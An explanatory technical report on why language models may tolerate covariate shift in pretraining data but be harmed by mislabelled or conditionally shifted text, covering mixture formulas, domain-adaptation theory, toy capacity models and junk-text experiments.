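# Why language models may be robust to covariate shift but vulnerable to mislabelled or conditionally shifted training data

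## The hypothesis and the terms it uses

In section 6 of *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026), Christopher Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto hypothesize that language models are "highly resistant to covariate shifts", meaning that they lose little when some of their training text differs in subject or style from the text on which people will judge them. "Incorrectly labeled" data, or more generally text that gives different answers to the same questions, can harm them. The paper's example is "The capital of France is Copenhagen". The researchers expect a model that reads this sentence often enough to learn the wrong capital.

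The hypothesis arose from experiments on web text. Developers usually remove low-quality pages before they train a model, but Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto found that unfiltered text did not hurt their larger models if they trained for long enough. They did not expect this of machine learning in general, because many papers describe the damage that mismatched training data can do. They proposed that language models may tolerate covariate shift but remain vulnerable to mislabelled or conditionally shifted data.

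The false capital example was an untested expectation. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, have since trained eight existing models further on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After 1,000 statements per target, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100% of direct comparisons. However, those models had already finished their original training, whereas the hypothesis concerns falsehoods mixed into the original training text.

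The wording also leaves open whether "sufficient instances" of the false sentence means a fixed number of copies or a share of all the training text about the French capital. Any large collection of web pages that contains the false sentence will also contain the true one, and the hypothesis does not specify how many false copies are needed relative to the number of true ones.

### How a language model learns from text

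A language model takes a stretch of text, called the context, and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write a sentence, the model repeats this step, adding each new token to the context. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) formally defines the prediction task as learning, for a given distribution over token sequences, a function that takes any opening part of a sequence and returns the probabilities of the next token.

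In pretraining, an algorithm starts with random values for the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) and adjusts them so that the model better predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a smaller, more selective dataset, such as questions with good answers. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto studied only pretraining, with models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters.

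The text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that includes spam, conspiracy theories and encyclopaedia articles. A filter is a rule or classifier that removes documents from a collection before training. Some filters remove almost everything. DCLM-Baseline, one of the filters in the comparison, kept roughly 2% of the data.

Training minimises the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text continues with "Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.99, the loss at that point is 0.01. At a probability of 0.6 it is 0.51, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The average over real text cannot reach zero, because the same words can continue in several ways. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) splits the average into the entropy of the data, which no model can reduce,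 and a second term that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the training text, whether or not that text is true.

Users see a model's words, not its probabilities. The greedy answer is the text a model produces by always taking the most probable next token, a procedure that *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) compares to classification. This answer can stay the same when the log loss changes. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 and a model that gives it 0.6 both answer "Paris", but the second has a much higher log loss on that token. Any claim that false text harms a model therefore has to specify how the harm is measured. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto used the log loss on held-out text and the scores on three sets of multiple-choice questions, but their remark about Copenhagen reads most naturally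 as a prediction about the greedy answer.

### Covariate shift, conditional shift and label shift

Statisticians describe a data source by its inputs x and its answers, or labels, y. The joint distribution of the two splits into factors, as Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, set out:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

Here p(x) is the frequency of each input and p(y|x) is the frequency of each answer to that input. Two sources can differ in either factor.

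Under covariate shift, p(x) differs between training and test data, but p(y|x) stays the same. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces the notion to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Suppose a travel website mentions the capital of France a thousand times for every mention of the capital of Mongolia, while a geography exam asks about each country once. The inputs have very different frequencies, but the right answers are still Paris and Ulaanbaatar.

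Under conditional shift, p(y|x) differs between data sources, so the same question can have different answers without either being a mistake. For example, some reference works list Sucre, the constitutional capital, as the capital of Bolivia, and others list La Paz, where the government sits. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses the example of names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States.

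Mislabelled data is the special case of conditional shift in which the answer is wrong, such as Copenhagen for the capital of France. How much the wrong answers agree also matters. The errors are random if a thousand pages each name a wrong capital of France at random, and consistent if all of them name Copenhagen, as in the authors' example.

Label shift uses the opposite factorisation, p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y). The frequency of each answer changes, while the distribution of inputs for any given answer stays the same. Suppose the task is to name a capital from one sentence of a guidebook, and two publishers describe every city in the same words but devote different numbers of pages to each. *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that label shift and covariate shift can hold together when the input determines the answer. A sentence about the Eiffel Tower means Paris whoever published it, but "The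 royal palace is a short walk from the canal" could describe Copenhagen or Amsterdam. If that sentence is equally common in descriptions of both, Copenhagen is right half the time for a publisher that covers the two cities equally, and three times in four for one that prints three pages on Copenhagen for every page on Amsterdam. The change in how often the cities come up has altered p(y|x), even though every statement in the guidebooks is true.

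Authors do not agree on these names. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in p(y|x), and give "concept shift" as a synonym. Michel's doctoral thesis, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), uses "label shift" for a change in p(y) with p(x|y) fixed, and "concept shift" for a change in p(y|x) with p(x) fixed. In *Shift Happens* (2021), concept shift requires both p(y|x) and p(x|y) to change while p(x) or p(y) stays fixed. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), treats "concept shift" and "conditional shift" as the same thing. This report uses "conditional shift", the least ambiguous of these terms, for any difference in p(y|x), whether or not p(x) also differs, and uses "label shift" as Michel does.

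### Inputs and answers in running text

Web text is not already divided into questions and answers as a quiz is. The usual approach, which *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* follows, is to treat the context as x and the next token as y, so every position in a document supplies one training example. The sentence "The capital of France is Copenhagen" supplies several, and nearly all of them are sound. For example, "France" follows "The capital of", just as it does in the true sentence. Only the example with the context "The capital of France is" has a wrong answer. Most of the tokens on a page full of false statements are likewise ordinary English.

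Each answer also becomes part of the next context, so p(x) and p(y|x) are less independent than they appear in the formula. Hupkes and colleagues note that in language modelling a change in p(x) can directly change p(y|x).

For this reason, one document can count as either kind of shift. Suppose a page from a novel in which Denmark has conquered France says that the capital of France is Copenhagen. If the page opens with the title and a plot summary, the context before "Copenhagen" is quite unlike a plain geography question, and a model can learn to continue with "Copenhagen" after that opening and with "Paris" everywhere else. The page is then a covariate shift relative to a geography quiz, because the input is unusual but the answer fits it. If the opening is deleted and only the sentence about the capital remains, the context is the same as in the quiz but the answer is different, which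 is a conditional shift. The opening served as a source marker, meaning anything in the context, such as a web address or a warning, that shows where a statement comes from or how far to trust it.

Hupkes and colleagues describe this conversion for classifiers of product reviews. "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software but praise in a review of mascara. If the input also names the kind of product, the labels no longer conflict and a covariate shift remains.

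A marker helps only if it is in the model's context. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto used models with a context of at most 1,024 tokens, so a disclaimer at the top of a long page would no longer be in context when the model predicted text further down. They also discuss documents whose words have been shuffled. At the first token of such a document, the context is empty, so the model has no way to tell that the document is shuffled.

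*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) states the problem in general form. Let X be the text and Z the relevant facts outside it, such as who wrote it. Two sources may agree on the answer given both X and Z but disagree given X alone. They may also disagree given only h(X), the model's internal representation of the text, which discards some of the text's information. In that case, a human reader could tell the sources apart but the model could not. Michel gives an example where Z matters. Some slurs are insults from one speaker but not from another, so even human annotators struggle to judge a remark without knowing who made it. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) includes such a hidden variable in its model of language, where each document has a latent context that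 changes which words are likely to follow the same opening.

This makes the hypothesis rather easy to protect from refutation. If someone trains a model on false documents and finds no harm, a defender can reply that the documents must have been distinguishable by their contexts, and so were a case of covariate shift. To rule out this reply, an experimenter has to decide before training which false statements share their contexts with the test questions.

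### Two meanings of "robust"

Much of the research on covariate shift examines how a trained model handles unfamiliar inputs, which is a different question from the one Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto raised. In the textbook case from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. According to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), language models handle mild changes fairly well, but their performance can drop abruptly when the input moves to another language or to highly specialised jargon. Lin and colleagues also cite failures on questions altered in simple ways that did not appear in the training data.

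The hypothesis is about how adding training data affects a model's performance. In the photograph example, the question is whether adding cartoons to the training set would make the classifier worse at photographs. For a language model, we could train one model on a body of English text and another on the same text plus a large quantity of Finnish forum posts, then give both the same test, such as English questions about capitals. If the forum posts contain no contrary answers to the test questions, the hypothesis predicts that the second model will do about as well as the first.

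Both situations are covariate shift because inputs have different frequencies in training and in the test. They differ in whether the training data included inputs like those in the test. Lin and colleagues explicitly assume overlap, which means that any text that could appear in the target data could also appear in the training data. Adding extra text to text from the target distribution preserves overlap. If a tenth of the training text comes from the target distribution, no target input can be more than ten times rarer in training than in the test. Overlap is not guaranteed when a model is tested on a language it was not trained on. The standard statistical correction weights each training example by the ratio of its test frequency to its training frequency. This correction also fails for inputs that never occur in training, because their ratio is infinite.

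The same model can therefore do well by one standard and badly by the other. For example, training on Finnish posts may not harm its English answers, while it still fails to answer questions in Mongolian. That failure would not be evidence against the hypothesis.

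## What probability theory predicts

Probability theory predicts exactly how added text affects an ideal model, one with unlimited training text and enough parameters to represent any set of probabilities. Real models fall short of this ideal, but the prediction still separates text that harms even an ideal model from text that does harm only because a model is too small or was trained on too little text.

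### The best prediction on mixed text

Call the target distribution T, and let S be any other source of text. Suppose a share a of the training examples comes from T and the rest from S. Among all the examples with a given context x, the share that comes from T is

w(x) = a p_T(x) / [a p_T(x) + (1 − a) p_S(x)]

This is Bayes' rule. It gives the chance that a context came from the target distribution, judging only by the words in it. The frequencies of the next token after x are then a weighted average of the frequencies in the two sources:

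p(y|x) = w(x) p_T(y|x) + (1 − w(x)) p_S(y|x)

The ideal model learns exactly these frequencies, p(y|x). For a model with probabilities q(y|x), the reducible part of the log loss at x is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[p(y|x)/q(y|x)] over the tokens that follow x. This divergence is zero only when q equals p.

*Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) uses a similar average to combine several predictors, each trained on its own source. Each predictor's weight at x depends on how common x is in its source, and a developer has to calculate these weights. A language model trained on a mixture isn't given weights or source labels, but minimising the log loss pushes it towards the same kind of average.

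Under pure covariate shift, p(y|x) is the same in both sources, so the average equals p_T(y|x) whatever the value of w(x). For example, adding a billion words about Danish football doesn't change the best prediction after "The capital of France is". Tian (2024) reaches this result in *Lecture 3*, a set of slides on covariate shift, by noting that the true probabilities minimise the log loss at every x separately. How often each x occurs therefore makes no difference.

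Junk text has different continuations from ordinary text, but usually in contexts that identify it as junk. Mohri and colleagues made one kind of junk from 10,000 invented words, each a random string of three to eight lowercase letters. Their generator cannot produce "The capital of France is", because "of" and "is" are too short. After those words, w(x) is exactly 1, so no amount of this junk changes the ideal prediction.

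Documents with shuffled words are harder to recognise, because the words are real. One experiment used two shuffled documents for every ordinary one, so w is 1/3 before the first word. Within a few words, the word order usually makes it clear which kind of document it is. The formula therefore predicts extra loss at the start of a document, which soon fades. Mohri and colleagues found this pattern in a model with 330 million parameters. The shuffled documents improved its average loss over whole documents, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers measured the loss on only the first token.

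The total extra log loss over a document also has a limit. The probability that the ideal model assigns to a document is the product of its probabilities for each token, and it is at least a times the probability under T alone, so the total extra log loss is at most −log a. With eight shuffled documents for every ordinary one, the most used in the experiments, a is 1/9 and the limit is 2.2, or about 0.002 per token over 1,024 tokens.

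This limit holds whatever S contains, even if it is full of false statements, as long as each document comes wholly from one source. The average log loss over long documents can therefore stay almost the same while a model learns a false fact, because learning it increases the loss on only a few tokens.

### The capital of France

Suppose that both sources contain the context "The capital of France is", and that the next word is always "Paris" in T and never "Paris" in S. The formula gives "Paris" a probability of w(x), so the log loss on the right answer is −log w(x). If the next word in S is always "Copenhagen", the greedy answer changes once w(x) falls below one half. If S contains many different cities instead, "Paris" can remain the greedy answer below one half, because the wrong cities split the remaining probability.

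| Continuations in the training text | Probability of "Paris" | Log loss on "Paris" | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% Paris, 10% Copenhagen | 0.90 | 0.105 | Paris |
| 40% Paris, 60% Copenhagen | 0.40 | 0.916 | Copenhagen |
| 40% Paris, 60% spread evenly over twenty other cities | 0.40 | 0.916 | Paris |

The losses are in nats (natural logarithms). The second and third rows have the same loss but different greedy answers, because in the third row each wrong city has a probability of only 3%, far below that of Paris. With twenty equally common wrong cities, Paris remains the most likely answer until w(x) falls to 1/21, or about 4.8%. At that point false statements outnumber true ones by twenty to one, and the loss on "Paris" is 3.04.

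A model that samples its answers according to their probabilities, instead of always giving the most probable one, is less robust to wrong labels. It would name Copenhagen one time in ten in the first row, and a wrong city six times in ten in the other two.

The phrase "sufficient instances" in the hypothesis must therefore refer to a proportion. A thousand copies of the Copenhagen sentence produce the first row if the training text also has 9,000 true statements in the same context, and the second row if it has 667. Adding text about other subjects, even a trillion tokens of it, would change neither row.

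False claims therefore displace obscure facts more easily than well-known ones. So many web pages correctly name the capital of France that a false answer would need an enormous number of copies to outnumber them. But if only three pages give a minor engineer's birthplace, four copies of the same wrong answer would outnumber the correct ones.

The count should include only false statements whose contexts resemble the test question. If every false page opens with a notice that it is fiction, w(x) stays near 1 for a question without that notice, at least for an ideal model. The count should also include paraphrases, which the formula leaves out. The formula treats "The capital of France is" and "France's capital city is" as unrelated contexts, but a real model generalizes from one to the other.

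### Covariate shift with limited data and limited models

The ideal model has unlimited data and can represent anything. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) examines what happens when a model can't represent everything. It studies maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the training answers most probable and so minimise the log loss. If some setting of the parameters reproduces the true p(y|x) exactly, the model is well specified, and as the data grow, the best policy is to weight every training example equally, even when the inputs have different frequencies in the target distribution. If no setting does, the best policy with enough data is the standard correction, which weights each example by the ratio of its input's frequency in the target distribution to its frequency in the training distribution.

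Shimodaira's result for well-specified models compared maximum likelihood only with weighted versions of itself, and only in the limit of unlimited data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, removed both restrictions. They proved that a well-specified model trained by maximum likelihood on n examples from a source S has, with high probability, an excess loss on T of at most a constant times

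Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) log(d/δ) / n

d is the number of parameters and δ is the maximum allowed chance of failure. The Fisher information matrices I_S and I_T measure how sharply the loss on S and T rises as the parameters move away from their true values. I_S⁻¹ reflects how uncertain the parameters remain after training on S, and I_T reflects how much that uncertainty affects the loss on T. Ge and colleagues also proved that no other method can beat the rate Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n by more than a constant factor.

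The paper's linear regression example shows the size of the effect. The source inputs have d features, each with mean zero and variance 1. The target inputs have the same variance, but their mean is at distance s from the source mean. The trace is then s² + d. With 100 features, a shift of length 5 raises the trace from 100 to 125, so the model needs about a quarter more data to reach the same bound. A shift of length 30 raises it to 1,000, requiring ten times the data. Even then, the excess loss falls to zero as n grows.

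These theorems describe training on S alone, whereas the hypothesis is about adding S to training text that already includes T. They still apply if we treat the combined text as the source. With n_T examples from the target and n_S from elsewhere, the total information is n_T I_T + n_S I_S, and the second term cannot reduce it. For a well-specified model, extra examples with correct answers therefore never worsen the leading term of the error, and they improve it if they provide any information about the parameters that matter on the target. This is one reason why text in an unrelated style might improve a model rather than just leave it unharmed.

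Covariate shift can do harm when the model is too simple. Suppose the true answer to an input x is x², the model can only fit straight lines, and the test inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best line for those inputs is x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of 0.0056. If we double the training set by adding inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, all with correct answers, the best line for the whole set is 2x − 2/3. Its error on the original inputs is 0.089, sixteen times as high. Every added example is right and p(y|x) is the same everywhere, but the line changes to fit inputs that the test never uses. Reweighting solves the problem by giving the added inputs no weight, and so does using a model that can fit parabolas. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that in some misspecified cases ordinary maximum likelihood converges to the wrong parameters even with unlimited data, while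 the weighted version finds the right ones.

Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified, in which case covariate shift should do less harm as models grow. However, their theorems require a model to be exactly well specified. The main result also assumes a single best setting of the parameters, whereas a neural network computes the same function if two of its hidden units swap places. The result requires a minimum number of examples, which in the paper's bounds grows as fast as d³ for linear regression and d⁴ for logistic regression, although the researchers say the second figure may be looser than necessary. For their smallest collection, Mohri and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on about 670 million distinct tokens, fewer than one per parameter. Ge and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which unweighted training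 is provably suboptimal for kernel methods, a more flexible family of models. The theorems help explain why capacity should matter for language models, but they don't guarantee anything about a particular transformer.

### The error that remains when sources disagree

If the two sources give different answers to the same input, no amount of data or capacity removes the conflict. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, made this precise for classifiers with two possible answers. They bound a classifier's error on T by the sum of three main terms:

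- its error on S
- half of a divergence between the inputs of S and T, which measures how differently the two sources expose disagreements between classifiers
- λ, the lowest combined error on S and T that any single classifier of the permitted kind can reach

The bound also includes a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, but λ does not. If the capital question is the only input, and one source labels it Paris while the other labels it Copenhagen, any classifier choosing between those two answers is right on one source and wrong on the other. λ is then 1, and the bound allows any error rate.

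They show that when a classifier is trained on a mixture, its error on the weighted mixture and its error on T differ by at most (1 − α)(½ × divergence + λ), where α is the weight on target examples. In the capital example the divergence is zero, because both sources contain only the one question. At α = 0.9 the best classifier answers Paris, with an error of 0.1 on the mixture and 0 on the target. At α = 0.4 it answers Copenhagen, with an error of 0.4 on the mixture and 1 on the target. The gaps of 0.1 and 0.6 both equal the limit.

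The divergence term and the mixture formula apply to different situations. The divergence term matters when a model learns from one source and is tested on the other. Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart, and the better it does, the larger the divergence and the weaker the guarantee. The guarantee weakens because the bound has to allow for the worst classifier in the permitted class, including one that does well on S and badly on inputs peculiar to T. The mixture formula applies when a model learns from both sources. Easily recognised text is then a good sign, because it has w(x) near 1 and does no harm. If a model makes no errors on a mixture that includes T, it makes none on T, however different the other inputs are.

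Mansour, Mehryar Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the theory to other measures of error. Their bound adds the smallest error that any permitted predictor can reach on the target, how far the trained predictor is from the best one for the source, a distance between the source and target inputs, and the average disagreement between the best source predictor and the best target predictor. The last term corresponds to λ, and they note that adaptation is possible only if the source and target answers are similar. Their proof needs a loss that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. The log loss has neither property, so these bounds apply to the model's greedy answer but not to its probabilities.

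Ben-David and colleagues expected differences in labelling to be small in practice and concentrated on differences in inputs. Mohri and colleagues treat differences in labelling as the greater danger. The bounds alone cannot settle which emphasis suits language models, because an upper bound limits how much harm unfamiliar inputs could do without showing that they do any.

An exact calculation of the harm exists for a simpler case. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, analysed ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The model learns from data with coefficients β and then faces a test with different coefficients β′. With no data it predicts zero, and its error is the squared length of β′ when all features vary equally. With unlimited data it learns β, and its error is the squared length of β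 − β′. More data helps if the second quantity is smaller, which works out as

(|β′| / |β|) cos θ > 1/2

where θ is the angle between the two sets of coefficients. Below that threshold, every additional example makes the test result worse. The amount of random noise in the answers does not move the threshold. In experiments with small transformers that had to infer a linear function from examples in their context, longer contexts likewise helped under weak shift and hurt under strong shift.

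Suppose that a share a of the examples follows the right coefficients β′ and the rest follow the exact opposite, −β′. The rule then implies that, with unlimited data, the model learns (2a − 1)β′, and its error is 4(1 − a)² times the squared length of β′. Training on this data is better than having no data only if a is above one half, the same threshold as in the Paris and Copenhagen example. If the wrong examples instead have answers that average zero, the model learns aβ′, which is smaller than β′ but points in the same direction, so the data always helps.

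Nguyen and colleagues also found that test error can first fall and then rise as training data accumulate. This happens when the conflict lies in features that vary little, because models need many examples to learn those features. The same may happen with facts rarely mentioned in a large corpus, though this is an analogy from regression and not a result about language models.

### Separate tasks in a model with enough capacity

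After their experiments, Mohri and colleagues devised two simplified models to explain the results. The first formalises the conjecture that large networks cope with bad data by processing it in components that do not interact with those for good data.

In this model, the training data come from k tasks, and a share p_i of the examples comes from task i. Each task has its own linear rule for turning an input vector into an output vector, plus random noise. The inputs of different tasks are orthogonal (perpendicular to each other), so the input alone reveals the task. A single matrix of rank r is used for all the tasks. Its rank is the number of independent input-to-output patterns it can hold, and represents the network's capacity.

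According to Proposition 7.1, the lowest achievable squared error is the unavoidable noise plus σ²_{r+1} + … + σ²_ρ. The σ's are the singular values, or strengths, of the patterns that the tasks require after accounting for their frequencies, ordered from strongest to weakest. The best matrix of rank r keeps the r strongest patterns and drops the rest. Once r reaches ρ, the number of distinct patterns, the sum is zero and the tasks don't interfere with each other.

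Suppose there are two tasks, with useful text making up 40% of the data and junk 60%. Inputs have length 1, and the tasks' rules send them to perpendicular outputs of length 1. The squared strengths of the two patterns are then 0.4 and 0.6. A rank-1 matrix keeps the junk pattern and drops the useful one, so it fails completely on useful text, although a rank-1 matrix trained on useful text alone would be perfect. A rank-2 matrix handles both tasks perfectly. This resembles what Mohri and colleagues saw in their smallest and largest models. They add that ordinary gradient methods will find the best solution in this setting when r is at least k, so the result doesn't depend on an unrealistic training method.

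The assumption of orthogonal inputs matters most because it rules out conditional shift. If both tasks instead have the same input, which the useful rule maps to u₁ and the junk rule to u₂, the best prediction at any rank is the weighted average 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Its squared error on the useful task is 0.36 times the squared distance between u₁ and u₂, or 0.72 if they are perpendicular and of length 1, and extra capacity does not reduce it. The proposition therefore supports robustness to covariate shift in an idealised case, but vulnerability to conditional shift follows only when the inputs are not orthogonal.

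Real text lies between the two extremes. A shuffled page uses the same words as an ordinary one, so their inputs overlap when the context is short and separate as it grows. The proposition also assumes exact averages over unlimited data, so it cannot show how many examples a model needs to separate the tasks, or what happens when the model is trained repeatedly on a small dataset.

Earlier theory by Cheng, Asi and Duchi suggests the same. As Mohri and colleagues summarise it, leaving data uncleaned is better if the model is accurate enough to represent how the noise arose, but cleaning makes learning more robust if the model is imperfect. This matches Shimodaira's distinction between well-specified and misspecified models.

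### When a filter helps

The second model drops the assumption that inputs are separable and can be used to study when removing documents helps. In it, a large, well-trained language model is assumed to answer a question x by a weighted vote among its training examples, where each example's weight is its similarity s(x, x_i) to the question. The probability of an answer is the share of the total weight that belongs to examples with that answer. If s is 1 for identical contexts and 0 for all others, this reduces to counting continuations, as in the table of capitals.

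Let P be the probability of the right answer without a filter. Suppose a filter keeps a share t of the weight behind the right answer and a share f of the weight behind all the wrong ones, and let r = f/t. After filtering, the right answer has weight Pt out of a total of Pt + (1 − P)f. Dividing the new probability by the old one gives 1/(P + (1 − P)r), and the reduction in log loss is the logarithm of that:

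gain = −log(P + (1 − P)r)

Mohri and colleagues state this as Fact C.2, for questions with a single right answer. The gain is positive when r is below 1, so the filter has to remove wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

In both of these examples, the right answer starts with probability P = 0.5. A filter that keeps 80% of the right weight and 40% of the wrong weight has r = 0.5. The gain is −log 0.75, or 0.288 nats, and the probability of the right answer rises to 0.667. A filter that keeps 1% of the right weight and 50% of the wrong weight has r = 50. The gain is −log 25.5, a loss of 3.24 nats, and the probability falls to about 0.02.

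A filter could act like the second one without checking whether pages are true. Suppose it removes nearly every page about France, true or false, because those pages are badly formatted. The remaining votes come from pages about other countries, which had little weight while better matches were available but now determine the answer. Mohri and colleagues raise this possibility for filters that remove 99% of the data. Aggressive filtering alone does not have this effect, since a filter that removes 99% of the examples at random has r = 1 and a gain of zero.

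If P is high, even a perfect filter helps little. The largest possible gain is 0.01 nats at P = 0.99, compared with 0.916 nats at P = 0.4, as in the second row of the table of capitals. Mohri and colleagues believe that P is high for many facts on the web, based on a small count of supporting and contradicting documents.

The weak point of this model is the similarity measure, which the researchers take as given. Suppose the training text has 1,000 sentences naming Paris as the capital of France, each with weight 1, and 100,000 sentences naming Copenhagen as the capital of Denmark. All of them are true, so adding the Danish sentences is a pure covariate shift. If a question about Denmark counts as 1% similar to a question about France, the Danish sentences have a total weight of 1,000 and P falls to 0.5. If the similarity is 0.01%, their total weight is 10 and P is 0.99. Whether language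 models resist covariate shift therefore depends on how finely they distinguish contexts, and Fact C.2 makes an assumption about this.

The formula also depends only on the proportions in the data, not the amount, so a random 1% sample gives the same predictions as the full collection. In the experiments the amount of text did matter, and unfiltered data may have done better largely because there was so much more of it. Fact C.2 can explain why a filter helps when it improves correctness, but it can't explain the harm from losing text.

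### Causes that the text does not record

Two sources can also disagree without either being wrong, if the answer depends on something the text does not record. When this unrecorded cause is more common in some settings than in others, p(y|x) varies between settings. More varied data does not make the answers agree, which is an objection to the common view that a large and varied training set solves the problem of distribution shift.

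For example, people who write "I rang the emergency number, which is" continue with 911 in the United States and 999 in Britain. Suppose Americans write 90% of such posts on one forum and 20% on another, Britons write the rest, and nothing else in the posts reveals the writer's country. The right probability of 911 is 0.9 on the first forum and 0.2 on the second. A model trained on equal numbers of posts from each gives 0.55, which is wrong for both, and its greedy answer on the second forum changes from 999 to 911. Further posts in the same proportions only make the estimate of 0.55 more precise. The error remains even though the training text includes the forum where the model will be used. A developer would have to make the proportions in the training data match that forum's or put the forum's name in the context.

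This is mathematically correct and is the mixture formula with w(x) = 1/2. It extends the hypothesised vulnerability to training data in which every statement is true, so fact-checking would remove nothing. It remains unclear how often the context actually lacks the information.

The most direct reply is that a neural network can infer hidden causes from clues. Suppose that 30% of British posts and 1% of American ones contain the spelling "colour" before the emergency number. In the pooled text, that spelling raises the probability of 999 from 0.45 to 0.96. Long contexts usually contain many such clues, and a model lowers its loss by using them. Defenders of the objection answer that a model trained on a fixed collection of text can never check its inferences about hidden causes, because it has no labels for them and cannot run experiments. This hardly matters for predicting the next word,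 which requires only the link between "colour" and 999, not the reason for it. It would matter more for a system that acts on its predictions, because its actions can break the links those predictions rely on.

People also write about causes explicitly. Many pages explain that emergency numbers differ by country, and a model that has learned this can apply it when a user mentions being in Leeds. If the user gives no hint of their location, the model can at best mention both numbers.

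Others expect the problem to fade with scale. They reason that a model of the true causes explains more text with fewer patterns, so training will favour it over a collection of coincidental correlations. This remains a conjecture, and image classifiers give some reason for doubt. Classifiers trained to tell water birds from land birds often rely on the background, even when the training set includes water birds photographed on land. However, they also seem to learn the features of the birds, and retraining only the last layer can be enough to make them use those features.

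Developers could also continue training the model on text from the setting where they will use it. For the second forum, this would lower the probability of 911 from 0.55 to the correct 0.2. The model would then be less accurate on the first forum than before, and developers would have to train it again to use it there.

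## Experiments that add junk text to pretraining data

In theory, a model with enough capacity and training data can learn from a mix of useful text and junk if the context shows which is which. Mohri and colleagues tested how closely real transformers match this ideal. They compared raw web text with filtered versions of it, then added artificial junk to the raw text.

In both cases they looked for the lowest loss a dataset can give, regardless of compute. They trained models of several sizes on each dataset, for many different lengths of time, and compared the best results. But for a developer with a fixed compute budget, training on poor documents leaves fewer steps for good ones.

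### Unfiltered web text against five filters

The experiments began with a pool of about 670 million tokens sampled at random from Common Crawl. Five filters turned this pool into five smaller datasets.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop word | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% | 338 million |
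| Repetition | Pages without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of the above and several similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that remain after removing duplicates and that a quality classifier scores highly | 2.1% | 14 million |

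Most runs repeated their dataset many times. The longest runs on the pool covered 100 billion tokens, or about 150 epochs (full passes through the data). To limit memorisation, the researchers tuned the weight decay, a setting that keeps the model's parameters small.

The models were tested on three other collections: the English part of C4 (cleaned web pages), FineWeb-Edu (educational pages) and Cosmopedia (text written by a language model). All three are cleaner than the pool, so testing on them favoured the filters.

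Filtering helped the model with 15 million parameters, which had a higher loss when trained on the pool than on the stop-word, repetition, English or RefinedWeb datasets. Longer training seemed unlikely to change that. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the pool gave a higher loss at first but eventually a lower loss than all five filtered datasets, and this happened sooner in larger models. A model with a billion parameters trained on the pool had the lowest loss, 3.37. Scores on three sets of multiple-choice questions followed roughly the same pattern, with much more noise.

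The English filter gives the clearest test of covariate shift. It removed 72% of the tokens, from pages that a classifier judged not to be in English, and the test text was in English. The larger models still reached a lower loss when those pages stayed in. This is close to the case of the Finnish forum posts, except that the English results were better with the foreign text rather than just unharmed.

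The removed pages may have helped only indirectly. A large model trained on a small dataset dozens of times starts to memorise it, and any additional text slows this down. Mohri and colleagues leave open whether the model learns something from low-quality text or whether the text mainly slows memorisation. The problem is worst for DCLM-Baseline, which left only 14 million tokens for models with up to a billion parameters. The researchers therefore repeated that comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, more than the RefinedWeb dataset contained. Training on the pool still gave better results, given a large enough model and enough training.

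Both explanations are compatible with robustness to covariate shift, since in either case the extra pages caused no lasting increase in the average loss. The comparison is much weaker evidence about the effects of false statements, because learning a few wrong facts would barely change the average loss.

### Random strings and shuffled documents

To test artificial junk, Mohri and colleagues kept the whole pool and added either pages of invented words or real pages with their words in random order. Any amount of either kind made the smallest model worse. As the models grew, the invented words did less harm, and adding an amount equal to 20% of the pool even lowered the loss slightly. The researchers suggest that adding this much slowed memorisation, or that the invented words happened to resemble real text in their lengths and spacing.

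Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, found similarly small effects with a different kind of noise. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture (124 million parameters) on 8 billion tokens of web text, to which they added tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. When noise made up 5% of the data, the loss on clean text rose by 0.2%. At 20% noise, it rose by about 1%, equivalent to a rise from 3.00 to 3.03. Part of this increase arose because the models given noisy data had trained on a smaller amount of clean text after the same number of steps.

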